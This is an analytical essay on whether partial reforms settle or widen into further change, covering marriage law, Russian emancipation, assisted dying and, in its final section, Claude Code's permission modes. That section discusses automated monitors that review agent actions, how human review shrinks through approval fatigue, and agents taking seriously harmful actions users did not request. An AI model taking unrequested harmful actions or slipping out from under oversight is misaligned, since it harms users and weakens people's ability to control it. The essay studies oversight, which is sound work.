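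In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2016), the political scientists Benjamin Bishin, Thomas Hayes, Matthew Incantalupo and Charles Anthony Smith tested whether advances in gay rights made people's attitudes more negative. They ran online experiments that showed some participants news of such advances and compared their attitudes with those of other participants. As a natural experiment, they also measured opinion around the Supreme Court's marriage rulings in June 2013. They found no backlash in the general public, among groups that tended to dislike gay people, or among people whose psychological traits might have made them more prone to it.

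The result is good evidence against a large, general shift in opinion, but surveys detect small shifts poorly. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and opinion near 50 percent, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points. An experiment would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 2-point shift. California's voters banned same-sex marriage in November 2008 by 52 to 48 percent, so a 2-point shift could have decided the outcome.

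Other evidence suggests that opinion does sometimes move against a group after it wins. In May 2003, 60 percent of Americans told Gallup that gay sex between consenting adults should be legal. In June the Supreme Court struck down the laws against it, and by late July the figure had fallen to 48 percent. It was back to 59 percent by 2007. The ruling may not have caused the drop, but a 12-point change in under three months is unlikely to be due to chance.

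Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) found a more complicated pattern in *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias*, which used responses from about a million visitors to a psychology website. Antigay bias was already declining in states that legalized same-sex marriage themselves, and it declined faster afterward. In the 15 states where same-sex marriage became legal only because of the Supreme Court's 2015 national ruling, bias then increased. The two groups of states differed in many other ways, and visitors to a psychology website aren't a random sample, but the increase is what Klarman would expect where a change comes from outside and ahead of local opinion.

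None of this stopped support for same-sex marriage from rising over the longer term. Gallup put it at 27 percent in 1996, 42 percent in 2004 and 60 percent in 2015. *Making Sense of the Marriage Debate*, an essay on Klarman's book in the Texas Law Review, notes that young people were vastly more supportive than their elders. Opponents who wanted to use the law to stop B therefore had to act soon.

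### What opponents got into law

The marriage cases allow a comparison of how long the legal reactions lasted.

| First step | What opponents did | When same-sex couples could marry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawaii: court ruling, 1993 | Won a 1998 amendment that let the legislature keep the ban | 2013 |
| Massachusetts: court ruling, 2003 | Failed in 2007 to get an amendment onto the ballot | 2004 |
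| California: court ruling, 2008 | Won an amendment that banned same-sex marriage, 2008 | For five months in 2008, then from 2013 |
| Maine: statute, 2009 | Won a referendum that repealed the law, 2009 | 2012 |
| Maryland: statute, 2012 | Forced a referendum and lost it, 2012 | 2013 |

California's backlash against same-sex marriage came when the issue had almost vanished from national politics. In October 2008, Christianity Today's *Whatever Happened to Gay Marriage as the Ultimate Wedge Issue* (2008) reported that the Republican presidential campaign had not run a single advertisement about it, and its writer found no mention of it in the 57 speeches on John McCain's website. A month later, opponents in California passed Proposition 8, which amended the state constitution. The measure needed only a majority of the Californians who voted, so it could pass without national attention to the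 issue.

Proposition 8 reversed the court's decision only for future couples. The state court upheld the measure in 2009 but preserved about 18,000 marriages that had already taken place, according to The New York Review of Books. Federal judges then struck down the measure. The appeals court held in *Perry v. Brown* that voters could not use a ballot measure "to single out a disfavored group for unequal treatment," and marriages resumed in June 2013 after the Supreme Court dismissed a final appeal on procedural grounds.

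Same-sex couples in Maryland had been marrying for six months by then. The state's highest court had ruled against them in 2007, but the majority said the legislature could grant them civil unions or marriage. The legislature passed a marriage law in 2012, and 52 percent of voters approved it that November. Lasting same-sex marriage therefore began slightly earlier in Maryland than in California, even though only California's court had ruled in favor of it. The California ruling still mattered to the 18,000 couples who married under it, and it may have helped supporters elsewhere.

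In all of these states, the reaction either delayed same-sex marriage or failed. The amendments passed in other states after the Massachusetts ruling also mostly delayed it. Same-sex marriage was already illegal in those states, so the amendments took nothing away at the time, but they prevented a later legislative majority from legalizing it through an ordinary law. Without federal court rulings, some of them would probably have outlasted the public opinion that produced them. California's voters didn't remove the unenforceable text of Proposition 8 from their constitution until 2024.

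By contrast, the Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, after 49 years. Polls generally showed that most Americans wanted to keep it, but its opponents built a lasting movement, gained influence in one party and helped elect presidents who appointed sympathetic judges. This organized minority fully reversed A without a general turn in public opinion.

### Organized countermobilization

The political scientist Eric Patashnik focuses on this kind of organization in *Countermobilization* (2023). He argues that policies themselves produce backlash when they impose losses on people, go further than their supporters can defend, or threaten arrangements people are strongly attached to. Polarized parties then give the injured groups allies who want to keep fighting. His cases include immigration, trade, health care and gun control, so he treats backlash as an ordinary risk of making policy rather than one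 limited to minority rights or courts.

This is compatible with Bishin and his colleagues' findings. A policy can leave average opinion unchanged and still give a few million people a strong reason to donate, vote in primaries and go to meetings. In a later book, *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021), Bishin and his coauthors argue that religious and political leaders produced much of what people took for a spontaneous public reaction against gay rights. On this view, A gives those leaders an opportunity, and a backlash depends partly on whether they think it is worth taking.

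The organized reaction against the Affordable Care Act, which expanded American health insurance in 2010, achieved a great deal but failed to repeal the law. Republicans campaigned against it and gained 63 seats in the House of Representatives that year. They then voted dozens of times to repeal all or part of it. In 2017, when they controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, the main repeal effort failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. By then millions of people had coverage that they would have lost, and they resisted repeal. Republicans did abolish the tax penalty for people without insurance, which was among the law's least popular parts.

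If B is a government-run insurance plan open to everyone, a popular idea among Democrats in 2009, the reaction to A may have made B even less likely, or B may have had no chance either way. The backlash may look more successful here because Congress hasn't created such a plan, but Democrats had already dropped it from the original bill because they couldn't find enough votes in the Senate.

Kansas is a clearer case of a reaction that blocked B and left A alone. In June 2022 the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* and let each state decide whether to ban abortion (A). Kansas abortion opponents already had an amendment on the August ballot declaring that the state constitution did not protect abortion, which would have cleared the way for a ban (B). The state is conservative, and the amendment's supporters had chosen a primary election, when turnout is usually low and most contested races are Republican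 ones. Turnout was far higher than state officials had forecast, and 59 percent of voters rejected the amendment. The vote did not affect the Supreme Court's decision, and abortion remained legal in Kansas while several neighboring states banned it.

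## Where the views part: first steps that stopped and first steps that led on

The reaction in Kansas came from people who disliked the first step (A). People who wanted A may react to it too. If the pressure-valve view is right, many of them will stop asking for more. They may instead conclude that change is possible and start asking for the next step (B).

Alexis de Tocqueville made the best-known argument that reform can increase pressure for further change in his 1856 history of the origins of the French Revolution. He thought that a bad government was usually in most danger when it began to reform, because people put up with hardships that seem inevitable but find them unbearable once someone suggests a way out. He added that ending some abuses draws attention to the rest.

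Tocqueville pointed out that France had been growing richer for 20 years before 1789 and that its government had become milder. Near Paris, officials had abolished forced labor on the roads and made the main tax on commoners fairer, and that region became the center of the Revolution. The old system had changed least around the mouth of the Loire, where people later fought against the Revolution.

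Tocqueville also blamed the way reformers talked. When Louis XVI tried to abolish forced road labor across the country in 1776, his decree explained that the poor had been working unpaid for the benefit of rich landowners. The government restored the system a few months later, so peasants had to return to work that the king himself had called unjust.

The regional comparison is fairly weak evidence because Paris differed from Brittany in much more than taxes, and the western revolt of 1793 had a lot to do with conscription and the treatment of priests. Russia is a better test.

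### The emancipation of the Russian serfs

In 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs, the peasants bound to nobles' estates, partly out of fear of revolt. Five years earlier he had told the Moscow nobility that it was better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below. In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015) examined whether emancipation reduced unrest as he had hoped.

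They compared serfs with peasants on land belonging to the state or the royal family. These peasants made up nearly half of the total, and the 1861 reform did not directly affect them. Bad harvests, or changes in how carefully officials recorded trouble, should have affected both groups, so a change that appeared only among serfs probably came from emancipation. The data, from a chronicle that Soviet historians had compiled from the archives, covered 3,615 disturbances in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871.

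In 1861 and 1862, serfs and former serfs refused to work for landlords, pay them or accept the terms of liberation about eight times as often as in the previous decade. Theft and violence roughly quadrupled. Neither rose among the other peasants. From 1863 the figures for former serfs returned to about their earlier level, although the remaining disturbances tended to be larger.

Officials reported to the tsar more often from 1858 to 1862, so better records might explain some of the increase. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only an archive made up mainly of political police records, and then using only the years 1858 to 1862. The increase was smaller but still large.

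The terms of emancipation explain most of the anger. Former serfs gained their personal freedom at once, but they had to buy the fields that they considered theirs, with payments spread over 49 years, and only if the landlord chose to sell. The landlords themselves drafted the charters that set each estate's plots and payments, and many used them to keep the best land. Peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863. The government appointed arbitrators to check the charters, but they were nobles too, and other landowners made life difficult for the sympathetic ones. (Leo Tolstoy, who served as an arbitrator, complained that people wanted to thrash him.)

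Finkel and colleagues found 387 disturbances in those two years that concerned liberation. They attributed 350 to dissatisfaction with its terms and only 30 to hope of a "second liberation," a rumored new manifesto in which the tsar would grant what peasants thought he had really intended. The researchers think raised expectations made the anger worse, but acknowledge that their data can't show expectations directly. So they have good evidence that a disappointing reform can cause unrest, but much less for Tocqueville's idea that people want more even when a reform gives them real relief.

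The study also can't show whether Alexander would have been safer if he had refused to reform. The level of unrest among state peasants indicates how much to expect from peasants whom the reform didn't touch. But state peasants weren't serfs, so their behavior can't show what serfs would have done after another decade of serfdom. More than 80 regiments helped suppress the unrest, and the second liberation never came, so if B is a larger transfer of land, the unrest failed to bring it about.

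In *The Tocqueville Paradox*, Finkel and Gehlbach later built a model in which people judge a reform against what the government promised. Say peasants start with 2. A modest reform promises them 4, and the local landlords deliver 3. An ambitious reform promises 10, and the landlords deliver 6. The peasants get twice as much from the ambitious reform, but they end up 4 short of the promise instead of 1, so they may be angrier. The model applies where the government relies on local people who would rather keep things as they are. The book that followed, *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*, describes similar unrest among the intended beneficiaries when revolutionary France abolished feudalism and when the Ottoman Empire ended private tax collection.

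Earl Grey's preference for a large reform over a small one therefore makes sense only if the government can deliver the large one. If opponents of A will be in charge of carrying it out, a modest promise may be safer.

### Assisted dying in Oregon and Canada

Many people would allow doctors to help a patient die if the patient is already close to death, but fear that the law will later cover people who could live for years. Oregon has limited its law to patients close to death for almost three decades, whereas Canada extended its law to the wider group within five years.

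Oregon's voters approved their law in 1994. It took effect in 1997, after a court challenge, and voters refused to repeal it that November. The law allows a doctor to prescribe lethal medication to a mentally capable adult if two doctors expect the patient to die within six months. The state has loosened other conditions. Since 2020 doctors have been able to waive the 15-day waiting period for patients who are unlikely to survive it, and in 2023 the legislature dropped the residency requirement, which the state had already stopped enforcing to settle a lawsuit.

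Canada's 2016 law on assisted dying covered adults whose suffering was intolerable and whose natural deaths were "reasonably foreseeable," according to the Government of Canada's *An Act to Amend the Criminal Code (medical assistance in dying)* (2020). In September 2019 a Quebec judge struck down the requirement of a foreseeable death. The federal government did not appeal and instead introduced a bill that dropped the requirement nationwide. The House of Commons of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code (medical assistance in dying)* (2020) shows that the bill also excluded people whose only condition was a mental illness. Parliament passed the bill in March 2021 but put an expiry date on that exclusion.

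| | Oregon | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of the law | Ballot measure, 1994 | Statute, 2016, after a Supreme Court ruling |
| Original limit | Death expected within six months | Death "reasonably foreseeable" |
| That limit today | Still in force in 2025 | Removed in 2021 |
| Who gives the drug | The patient takes it | Usually a doctor or nurse practitioner |
| Mental illness alone | Does not qualify | Due to qualify on March 17, 2027, unless Parliament acts |
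| Requests made in advance, for a time when the patient can no longer consent | Not allowed | Allowed by Quebec since 2024, with a federal bill pending |

Critics of Canada's law see a slippery slope. In a debate transcribed by openparliament.ca, one member of parliament complained that the original safeguards had proved "short-lived." But it's doubtful that the 2016 law caused the widening. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada had struck down the ban on assisted dying for competent adults with a "grievous and irremediable" condition that caused them intolerable suffering, whether or not they were dying. A year later Parliament added a requirement that they be dying, which the Quebec judge struck down, partly on grounds of equality. If Parliament had passed nothing in 2016, the Supreme Court's ruling would have taken effect without that requirement. So the 2016 law may have delayed the widening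 by almost five years.

American patients had no similar ruling to rely on. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1997 that the Constitution contained no right to assisted suicide, so an Oregonian with years to live could not easily get a court to widen the state's law. The requirement that patients take the drug themselves also makes advance requests for people with dementia almost impossible, whether or not voters support such requests.

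In the preamble to the 2016 law, Canada's Parliament also committed the government to explore requests by mature minors, advance requests, and requests based on mental illness alone, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Legislative Background*. Legislators presumably expected to settle some of these questions later. Canada is therefore a poor guide to what happens when people adopt A and intend to stop there.

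Canada's experience with mental illness fits the slippery slope account less well. Since 2021, the law has been set to allow assisted death for mental illness alone unless Parliament prevents it, and governments have repeatedly postponed the change. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended that the government "indefinitely exclude" these patients from medical assistance in dying, or MAID (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa should 'indefinitely exclude' people with mental illness from MAID*, 2026). In October the government introduced Bill C-41 to do so.

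The same bill would let provinces permit advance requests, which Justice Minister Sean Fraser called "the next frontier" (Western Standard, *Alberta rejects advance MAID requests as Liberals expand access*). Parliament would thus close off one extension of the law while opening the way to another. In November the House of Commons voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to committee (The Canadian Press, *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases*, 2026). Marcus Powlowski, a Liberal who had chaired the committee on assisted dying, wanted to split the bill because some members might support only one half.

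Combining the two gives the government some leverage. If the bill fails and nothing replaces it by March 17, people whose only condition is a mental illness will become eligible. A member who dislikes advance requests but fears that outcome more has a reason to vote for both.

### Registered partnerships and marriage

Denmark created the first national registered partnership for same-sex couples in 1989, giving them most of the legal rights of marriage without the name. Several other European countries followed. Here A is a registered partnership and B is marriage.

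| Country | Partnership | Marriage | How marriage came, or what stood in its way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 1989 | 2012 | Parliament voted for it |
| Netherlands | 1998 | 2001 | Parliament voted for it |
| Germany | 2001 | 2017 | Parliament voted for it |
| Switzerland | 2007 | 2022 | Parliament voted for it and a referendum confirmed it |
| Austria | 2010 | 2019 | The constitutional court ordered it |
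| Czech Republic | 2006 | Not by 2025 | Parliament expanded partnership rights instead |
| Hungary | 2009 | Not by 2025 | The constitution reserves marriage for a man and a woman |
| Croatia | 2014 | Not by 2025 | The constitution reserves marriage for a man and a woman |
| Italy | 2016 | Not by 2025 | Parliament had not voted for it |

The countries in the lower half of the table may only need more time. In 2011 Denmark's partnership law was 22 years old and would have looked like a lasting settlement, but marriage came the next year. Germany took 16 years to go from partnership to marriage, while Italy's law is about 10 years old and Croatia's is 12.

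In Hungary and Croatia, the constitution is a more likely explanation for the lack of same-sex marriage than satisfaction with partnerships. Croatian voters approved the constitutional ban in a December 2013 referendum, and parliament created partnerships the following year. People there who feared same-sex marriage could accept partnerships knowing that marriage was already much harder to get. Volokh recommends the same arrangement to moderates on guns.

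Public opinion is an even more serious confounder. Countries that created partnerships early were mostly those where acceptance of gay people was already growing, and that growth could have produced both the partnership and the marriage laws. Bulgaria and Romania had neither by 2025, but this is weak evidence that refusing partnerships prevented marriage. Spain legalized same-sex marriage in 2005 without a national partnership law.

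Still, partnership seems to have changed the later debate. In Austria, the constitutional court ruled in 2017 that keeping two separate institutions was itself discriminatory, which it couldn't have said if Austria had had only one. In Germany, courts spent years removing differences between partners and spouses in pensions, inheritance tax and income tax. By 2017 the main right that partners still lacked was joint adoption. Marriage had become a smaller step, so its supporters had less to gain and its opponents less to fear. A smaller next step could be more or less likely to pass, depending on which side loses interest faster.

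To estimate the effect of partnership laws, a researcher would need countries where opinion was moving the same way before some adopted such laws and others narrowly rejected them. Europe has only a few dozen countries, and they copy each other and answer to some of the same courts, so even a careful estimate would be very uncertain.

### Three questions that divide the views

People who expect A to settle a matter and people who expect it to lead to further steps disagree mostly about three things. The table lists what we should observe if each side is right.

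| Question | If A settles the matter | If A leads on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the demand have a limit that A reaches? | Most people who wanted A were never interested in B, and their campaign winds down | Many people wanted B from the start, and their campaign moves on to it |
| Can those who accept A bind those who come later? | Newcomers who want B need the consent of people who oppose it | Newcomers can win B from a court or a bare majority |
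| Does experience of A change what people want or believe about B? | Support for A grows while support for B stays flat or falls | Support for B grows faster than in similar places without A |

The best evidence of where a demand will stop is what people asked for before they got anything. Russian peasants wanted the land as well as their freedom, so a reform that made them pay for the land was unlikely to satisfy them. American campaigners for assisted dying have mostly asked for laws like Oregon's, and have put much of their effort into passing them in other states. The Lion's *Canadian committee rejects assisted suicide for mental illness* reports that thirteen states and Washington, D.C., now allow the practice. Some campaigners may want to go further, but with dozens of states left to win, the movement has less reason to reopen Oregon's law.

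The Lion reports that in a May 2026 Angus Reid Institute poll, 77 percent of Canadians supported the original 2016 assisted dying law and 53 percent supported the wider 2021 law. For assisted dying on the basis of mental illness alone, 43 percent were in favor and 39 percent opposed. At least 24 percent therefore supported the original law but not its extension. A could have been enough for these voters, and anyone trying to stop at A would have needed their help, but they were too few to make the extension unpopular. The poll was also taken after ten years of assisted dying, so it can't show where Canadians' limits were in 2016.

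Few people have used the 2021 extension. Of the 16,499 people who had assisted deaths in Canada in 2024, more than 95 percent had a terminal illness, according to Global News' *After 10 years of MAID, key report on mental illness expansion nears*. But even a small demand can change the law, as it did in the Quebec case, which only two people brought.

Neither of those people was close to death, and neither had agreed to a rule that excluded them. The same is true of Lisa Marr, a retired paramedic in Nova Scotia who has lived with mental illness for more than five decades. She told CityNews (*"A stab in the back"*, 2026) that assisted death should be an option for people who can't get better however much treatment they endure. A politician who accepts A as a final settlement cannot speak for her. Concessions are credible only if each side can defend its half of the deal, and the people excluded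 here had no share in it.

Judges can't bind their successors either, as American law on privacy illustrates. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptives in a case about married couples. By Volokh's count, four of the seven justices in the majority thought the decision gave no support to a broader right of sexual freedom. At oral argument, Justice Byron White suggested that abortion was "a rather different problem." The Court extended the right to unmarried people in 1972 and relied on both cases to recognize a right to abortion in 1973, over White's dissent. In 2003 it started from the 1965 case in striking down laws against gay sex.

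The justices' assurances were probably sincere. They just had no power over how other judges would use the decision, and White couldn't even hold his own colleagues to the distinction he had drawn. (The Court's reversal on abortion in 2022 shows that later judges can move the law back as well.)

Canada's exclusion of mental illness may be open to the same kind of challenge. In *Dissenting Report* (2026), Senators Moodie, Wallin and Wells rejected the parliamentary committee's conclusion and asked the government to refer the question to the Supreme Court. If the Court decided that the exclusion violated patients' rights, an exclusion meant to last "indefinitely" could be short-lived. Before relying on a line like this, people who fear B should find out who could challenge it and which body would decide.

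It is harder to find out whether experience of A changes people's views of B. A thermostatic public wants less after it gets some of what it wanted, while Tocqueville's public wants more. Experience could also change what people believe without changing what they value. Suppose half of B's opponents fear that doctors will abuse it, and the other half think it is wrong in principle. Ten years of A without scandal might win over many of the first half, but should have little effect on the others. A campaigner who wants to know how safe A is should therefore ask B's opponents, before A passes, why they oppose B. A successful A could weaken opposition to B if most opponents are worried about practical risks, but probably won't if most object in principle.

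Canadian doctors have drawn different conclusions from the same experience of assisted dying. Tim Holland, who has provided assisted deaths since they became legal, told CityNews that deciding whether a patient can recover is difficult for both physical and mental illness, but "doable in both." Sanjeev Sockalingam, the chief medical officer of a large mental health hospital, said that assessors would find it very hard to predict whether someone with a mental illness would recover. The government sided with the doubters, and Fraser cited the lack of medical consensus and concerns he had heard that people who couldn't get mental health care might turn to assisted death (CityNews, *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID*, 2026).

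Those are mostly practical objections, so they could weaken if doctors found a reliable way to identify patients who won't recover, or if care became easier to get. Sockalingam told a parliamentary committee that he would support the extension only if there were agreed, evidence-based criteria and a well-funded mental health system. Opponents who reject assisted death for mental illness on principle may be winning for now, but they are relying on allies whose opposition is conditional.

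## Narrow permissions for AI agents

Canadians have had ten years to change their minds about assisted dying. Opinions about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands or sending messages, can change much faster. A keen user can gain experience from hundreds of sessions in a few months, and the company behind an agent can change the agent's rules with a software update.

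Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs software on a programmer's own computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before every command and every change to a file. Users could also turn on bypass mode, which lets Claude do almost anything without a check. Manual approval is the first step (A), and bypass mode is the next (B). A programmer who wants help but fears an unsupervised agent can accept A, but like the San Diego resident, must then judge whether A makes B more likely. Any user can move to B by changing a setting, without a vote by a legislature.

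### How auto mode became the default

On March 24, 2026, Anthropic previewed a step between the two, called auto mode. A second AI model reviews Claude's actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's project. The rest run without a prompt. If an action is blocked, Claude tries another approach or asks the user, and after many blocks the user must approve actions manually again. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described this as "a middle path" for people who wanted to start a long task and walk away.

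Anthropic extended auto mode to its Pro plan in May, and in June it let customers on three outside cloud platforms opt in (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change of default in August, and Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirmed that it had taken effect on August 14. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, shows how far the new default had spread by early December.

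| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
| --- | --- |
| March 24 | Preview for the Team plan |
| May 18–22 | Available on the Pro plan |
| June 1–5 | Available on three outside cloud platforms, for customers who opt in |
| July 10 | Generally available |
| August 14 | Default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| October 22 | Announced as the default in most Claude apps on those plans, starting the following week |
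| Early December | Default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, in current versions |

Users can still return to manual approval with a keystroke, and administrators can turn auto mode off. But Vonk (2026), who had already chosen to use auto mode, pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who have never thought about whether to use it.

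In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic originally described the mode as mainly for people who were already skipping all checks. It called the mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action, and advised against using it in place of careful review on important systems. Less than five months later, auto mode was the starting point for careful reviewers too. That looks like a slippery slope, though Anthropic's defense is that very few users were reviewing carefully.

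### What users did as they gained experience

In February, before auto mode existed, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. People who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent of sessions.

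The share of users who let an agent run without approval can rise with experience even if nobody comes to trust it more, because people who dislike an agent tend to stop using it. Suppose 100 people start using Claude Code and 20 of them let it run without approval from the first day. If all 20 keep using it but only 30 of the other 80 do, the share will rise from 20 to 40 percent, although nobody has changed their habits.

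The study also raises the possibility that some users may have wanted more independence for the agent from the start, but took a while to change the default setting, which required manual approval. In that case, A only delayed their move to B and didn't create their demand for it.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work Claude does in response to one message. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as a sign that users learn when to step in. Experienced users may also be setting longer tasks, which give them more to interrupt. If their turns contained 30 actions and new users' turns contained 10, experienced users would interrupt less often per action, 3 times per 1,000 actions compared with 5 for new users.

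The Decoder reports that the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic thought its models could handle more independence than users gave them, and called this gap a "deployment overhang." It cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because METR measures how long a person would need, and Claude may finish the same task much sooner. But a company that believes its models are underused has a reason to regard frequent permission prompts as a waste of its product.

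### Whether anyone was reading the prompts

In August Anthropic reported that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Its figure in March was 93 percent, though the company doesn't say whether it counted both in the same way. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than requests to run commands and are usually easier to understand. But people also reject plans because they want a different feature, so the difference in rates exaggerates how much more carefully they check plans for danger.

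Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught only 6 of the commands it missed, so combining their judgment with the automated check would still have blocked less than 90 percent.

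Programmers working on their own projects have more to lose, so they probably do better than the testers. A more convincing result is that refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Repeated prompts seem to exhaust users and make them less cautious, which makes the prompts less useful. Exhaustion has the opposite effect on the legislators Schraub describes, who stop granting requests.

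Many users had arranged not to be asked for permission. By June, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing approval for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and nearly all of these approvals were broad enough to permit almost anything. The share of users with a standing approval was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, though some of this growth may have come from people leaving old approvals in place. About 62 percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

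All these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits when people let its agents run for longer because they use more of what it sells. The August post presents auto mode as a way to leave new models working for hours. It says that at business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25 percent more pull requests (packages of code changes ready for review). This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because keen programmers may be both more productive and quicker to adopt new features.

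Some of the figures reflect poorly on Anthropic. If users approve almost everything, the safeguard the company had relied on by default gave little protection. But the same figures helped it justify replacing that safeguard, so publishing them wasn't entirely against its interests.

### Slope, pressure valve or change of form

On one reading of this history, narrow permission increases demand for wider permission. People who would never have started with an unsupervised agent start with a supervised one, find that it rarely does harm, get tired of the prompts and turn them off. The rise with experience and the spread of standing approvals both fit this account, but they would also fit if people had wanted an unsupervised agent all along.

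Auto mode may instead reduce the pressure to remove checks altogether. Some users like auto mode best but would rather have no checks than constant prompts. If they can choose only between manual approval and bypass mode, they will choose bypass mode, like the 18 percent of voters in the variation on Volokh's camera example. The payroll company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, reportedly adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing checks altogether. Anthropic chose Gusto to illustrate its announcement, so the example shows only that this can happen.

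Other users like auto mode best but prefer manual approval to bypass mode. Without auto mode they would have stayed at A, so it moves them toward B. The net effect depends on how many users are in each group and how carefully the second group was reviewing.

Suppose there are 100 sessions, 25 in bypass mode and 75 with manual approval, each with one dangerous command. Then 60 of the manual sessions switch to auto mode, along with either 15 of the bypass sessions or none. The table uses the 89 percent block rate from Anthropic's study to show how many of the 100 commands would run.

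| | If users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, like the testers | If users refuse 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before auto mode | 90 | 29 |
| After, if 15 bypass sessions switch | 31 | 19 |
| After, if no bypass sessions switch | 45 | 32 |

Auto mode is an improvement even when nobody leaves bypass mode if real users are as inattentive as the testers, but if they are careful, enough bypass sessions must switch to it. The share of sessions that begin in bypass mode is therefore the most important number for judging the pressure-valve reading. Anyone who thinks users are careful also needs it to decide whether the new default was a good idea.

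A third possibility is that oversight has changed form without shrinking. Anthropic concluded from the February study that overseeing agents would require new kinds of monitoring and better ways for people and agents to manage risk together. Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs agents overnight and has people review the finished work in the morning.

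Anthropic oversees its own agents in a similar way. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that two Anthropic employees said almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. In September, Anthropic published figures on this oversight in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* summarizes. About 30,000 agents were working at the same time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action first and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in a month with a billion decisions. People reviewed about 50 high-priority cases a week, or one for every 4.5 million decisions.

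Engineers also look at what their agents produce, so human oversight isn't limited to those 50 cases. But people now see a far smaller fraction of what the agents do than they would under manual approval. The claim that oversight hasn't shrunk depends on counting a model's review as oversight and believing that it works about as well as a person's.

Anthropic offers some evidence that auto mode works better than manual approval. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But this comparison doesn't account for how often each kind of session is flagged. If the systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, such actions would occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of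 every 10,000 auto mode sessions.

If oversight is only changing form, people who stop approving commands should spend more effort reviewing plans and finished work. Anthropic could check whether these users read plans more often after August, and whether they still reject about 39 percent of them. Vonk's experience suggests otherwise, because he stopped reviewing plans in June, when he moved all his work to auto mode. He is only one user, but people seemed to take plan review more seriously than other kinds of approval.

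### The missing figure on bypass mode

Anthropic does not appear to have published what share of sessions after August began in bypass mode. That share should have fallen if the pressure-valve reading is right, and stayed the same or risen if the change of default made people more comfortable with unsupervised agents.

There is reason to doubt that the new default caused a large fall in the use of bypass mode. A default mostly affects people who have never chosen a setting, and people who start in bypass mode have usually chosen to. Anthropic said that users who had set a different default might be asked once whether they wanted to switch, and that nothing would change for anyone who had pinned one. Auto mode had been available to Team customers since March and to Pro customers since May, yet a quarter of sessions still began in bypass mode when Anthropic published its figures. The share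 might have been higher without auto mode, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

The order of the rollout would allow a better test, because enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API kept the old default after August 14. If the bypass share fell from 25 to 15 percent on the plans that changed and from 25 to 22 percent on those that didn't, the new default would probably account for about 7 of those 10 points. Anthropic would have to follow the same users through the change, because new users starting in auto mode would lower the bypass share of all sessions even if every existing bypass user carried on as before.

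### The protest in July and the changes in November

Users did successfully resist one loosening of the rules. On July 1 an update let Claude carry on with its own best judgment if the user didn't answer a question within 60 seconds. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, whose account relies largely on research by Claude itself, found no mention of the change in the release notes. A complaint on the site GitHub drew 384 votes of support and 143 comments. On July 3 Anthropic made the timeout optional. (The same update renamed the "default" permission mode "Manual," which was convenient, because six weeks later it stopped being the default on several plans.)

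The reversal was still in place in early December, when Anthropic's documentation said that no mode, not even bypass mode, automatically answers Claude's questions to the user. But auto mode still became the default in August despite the protest. One explanation is that Anthropic announced auto mode a week ahead and let people decline it. Another is that permission prompts are about whether a command is safe, which a second model may judge better than a tired person, whereas Claude's questions are usually about what the user wants, which a second model can't know.

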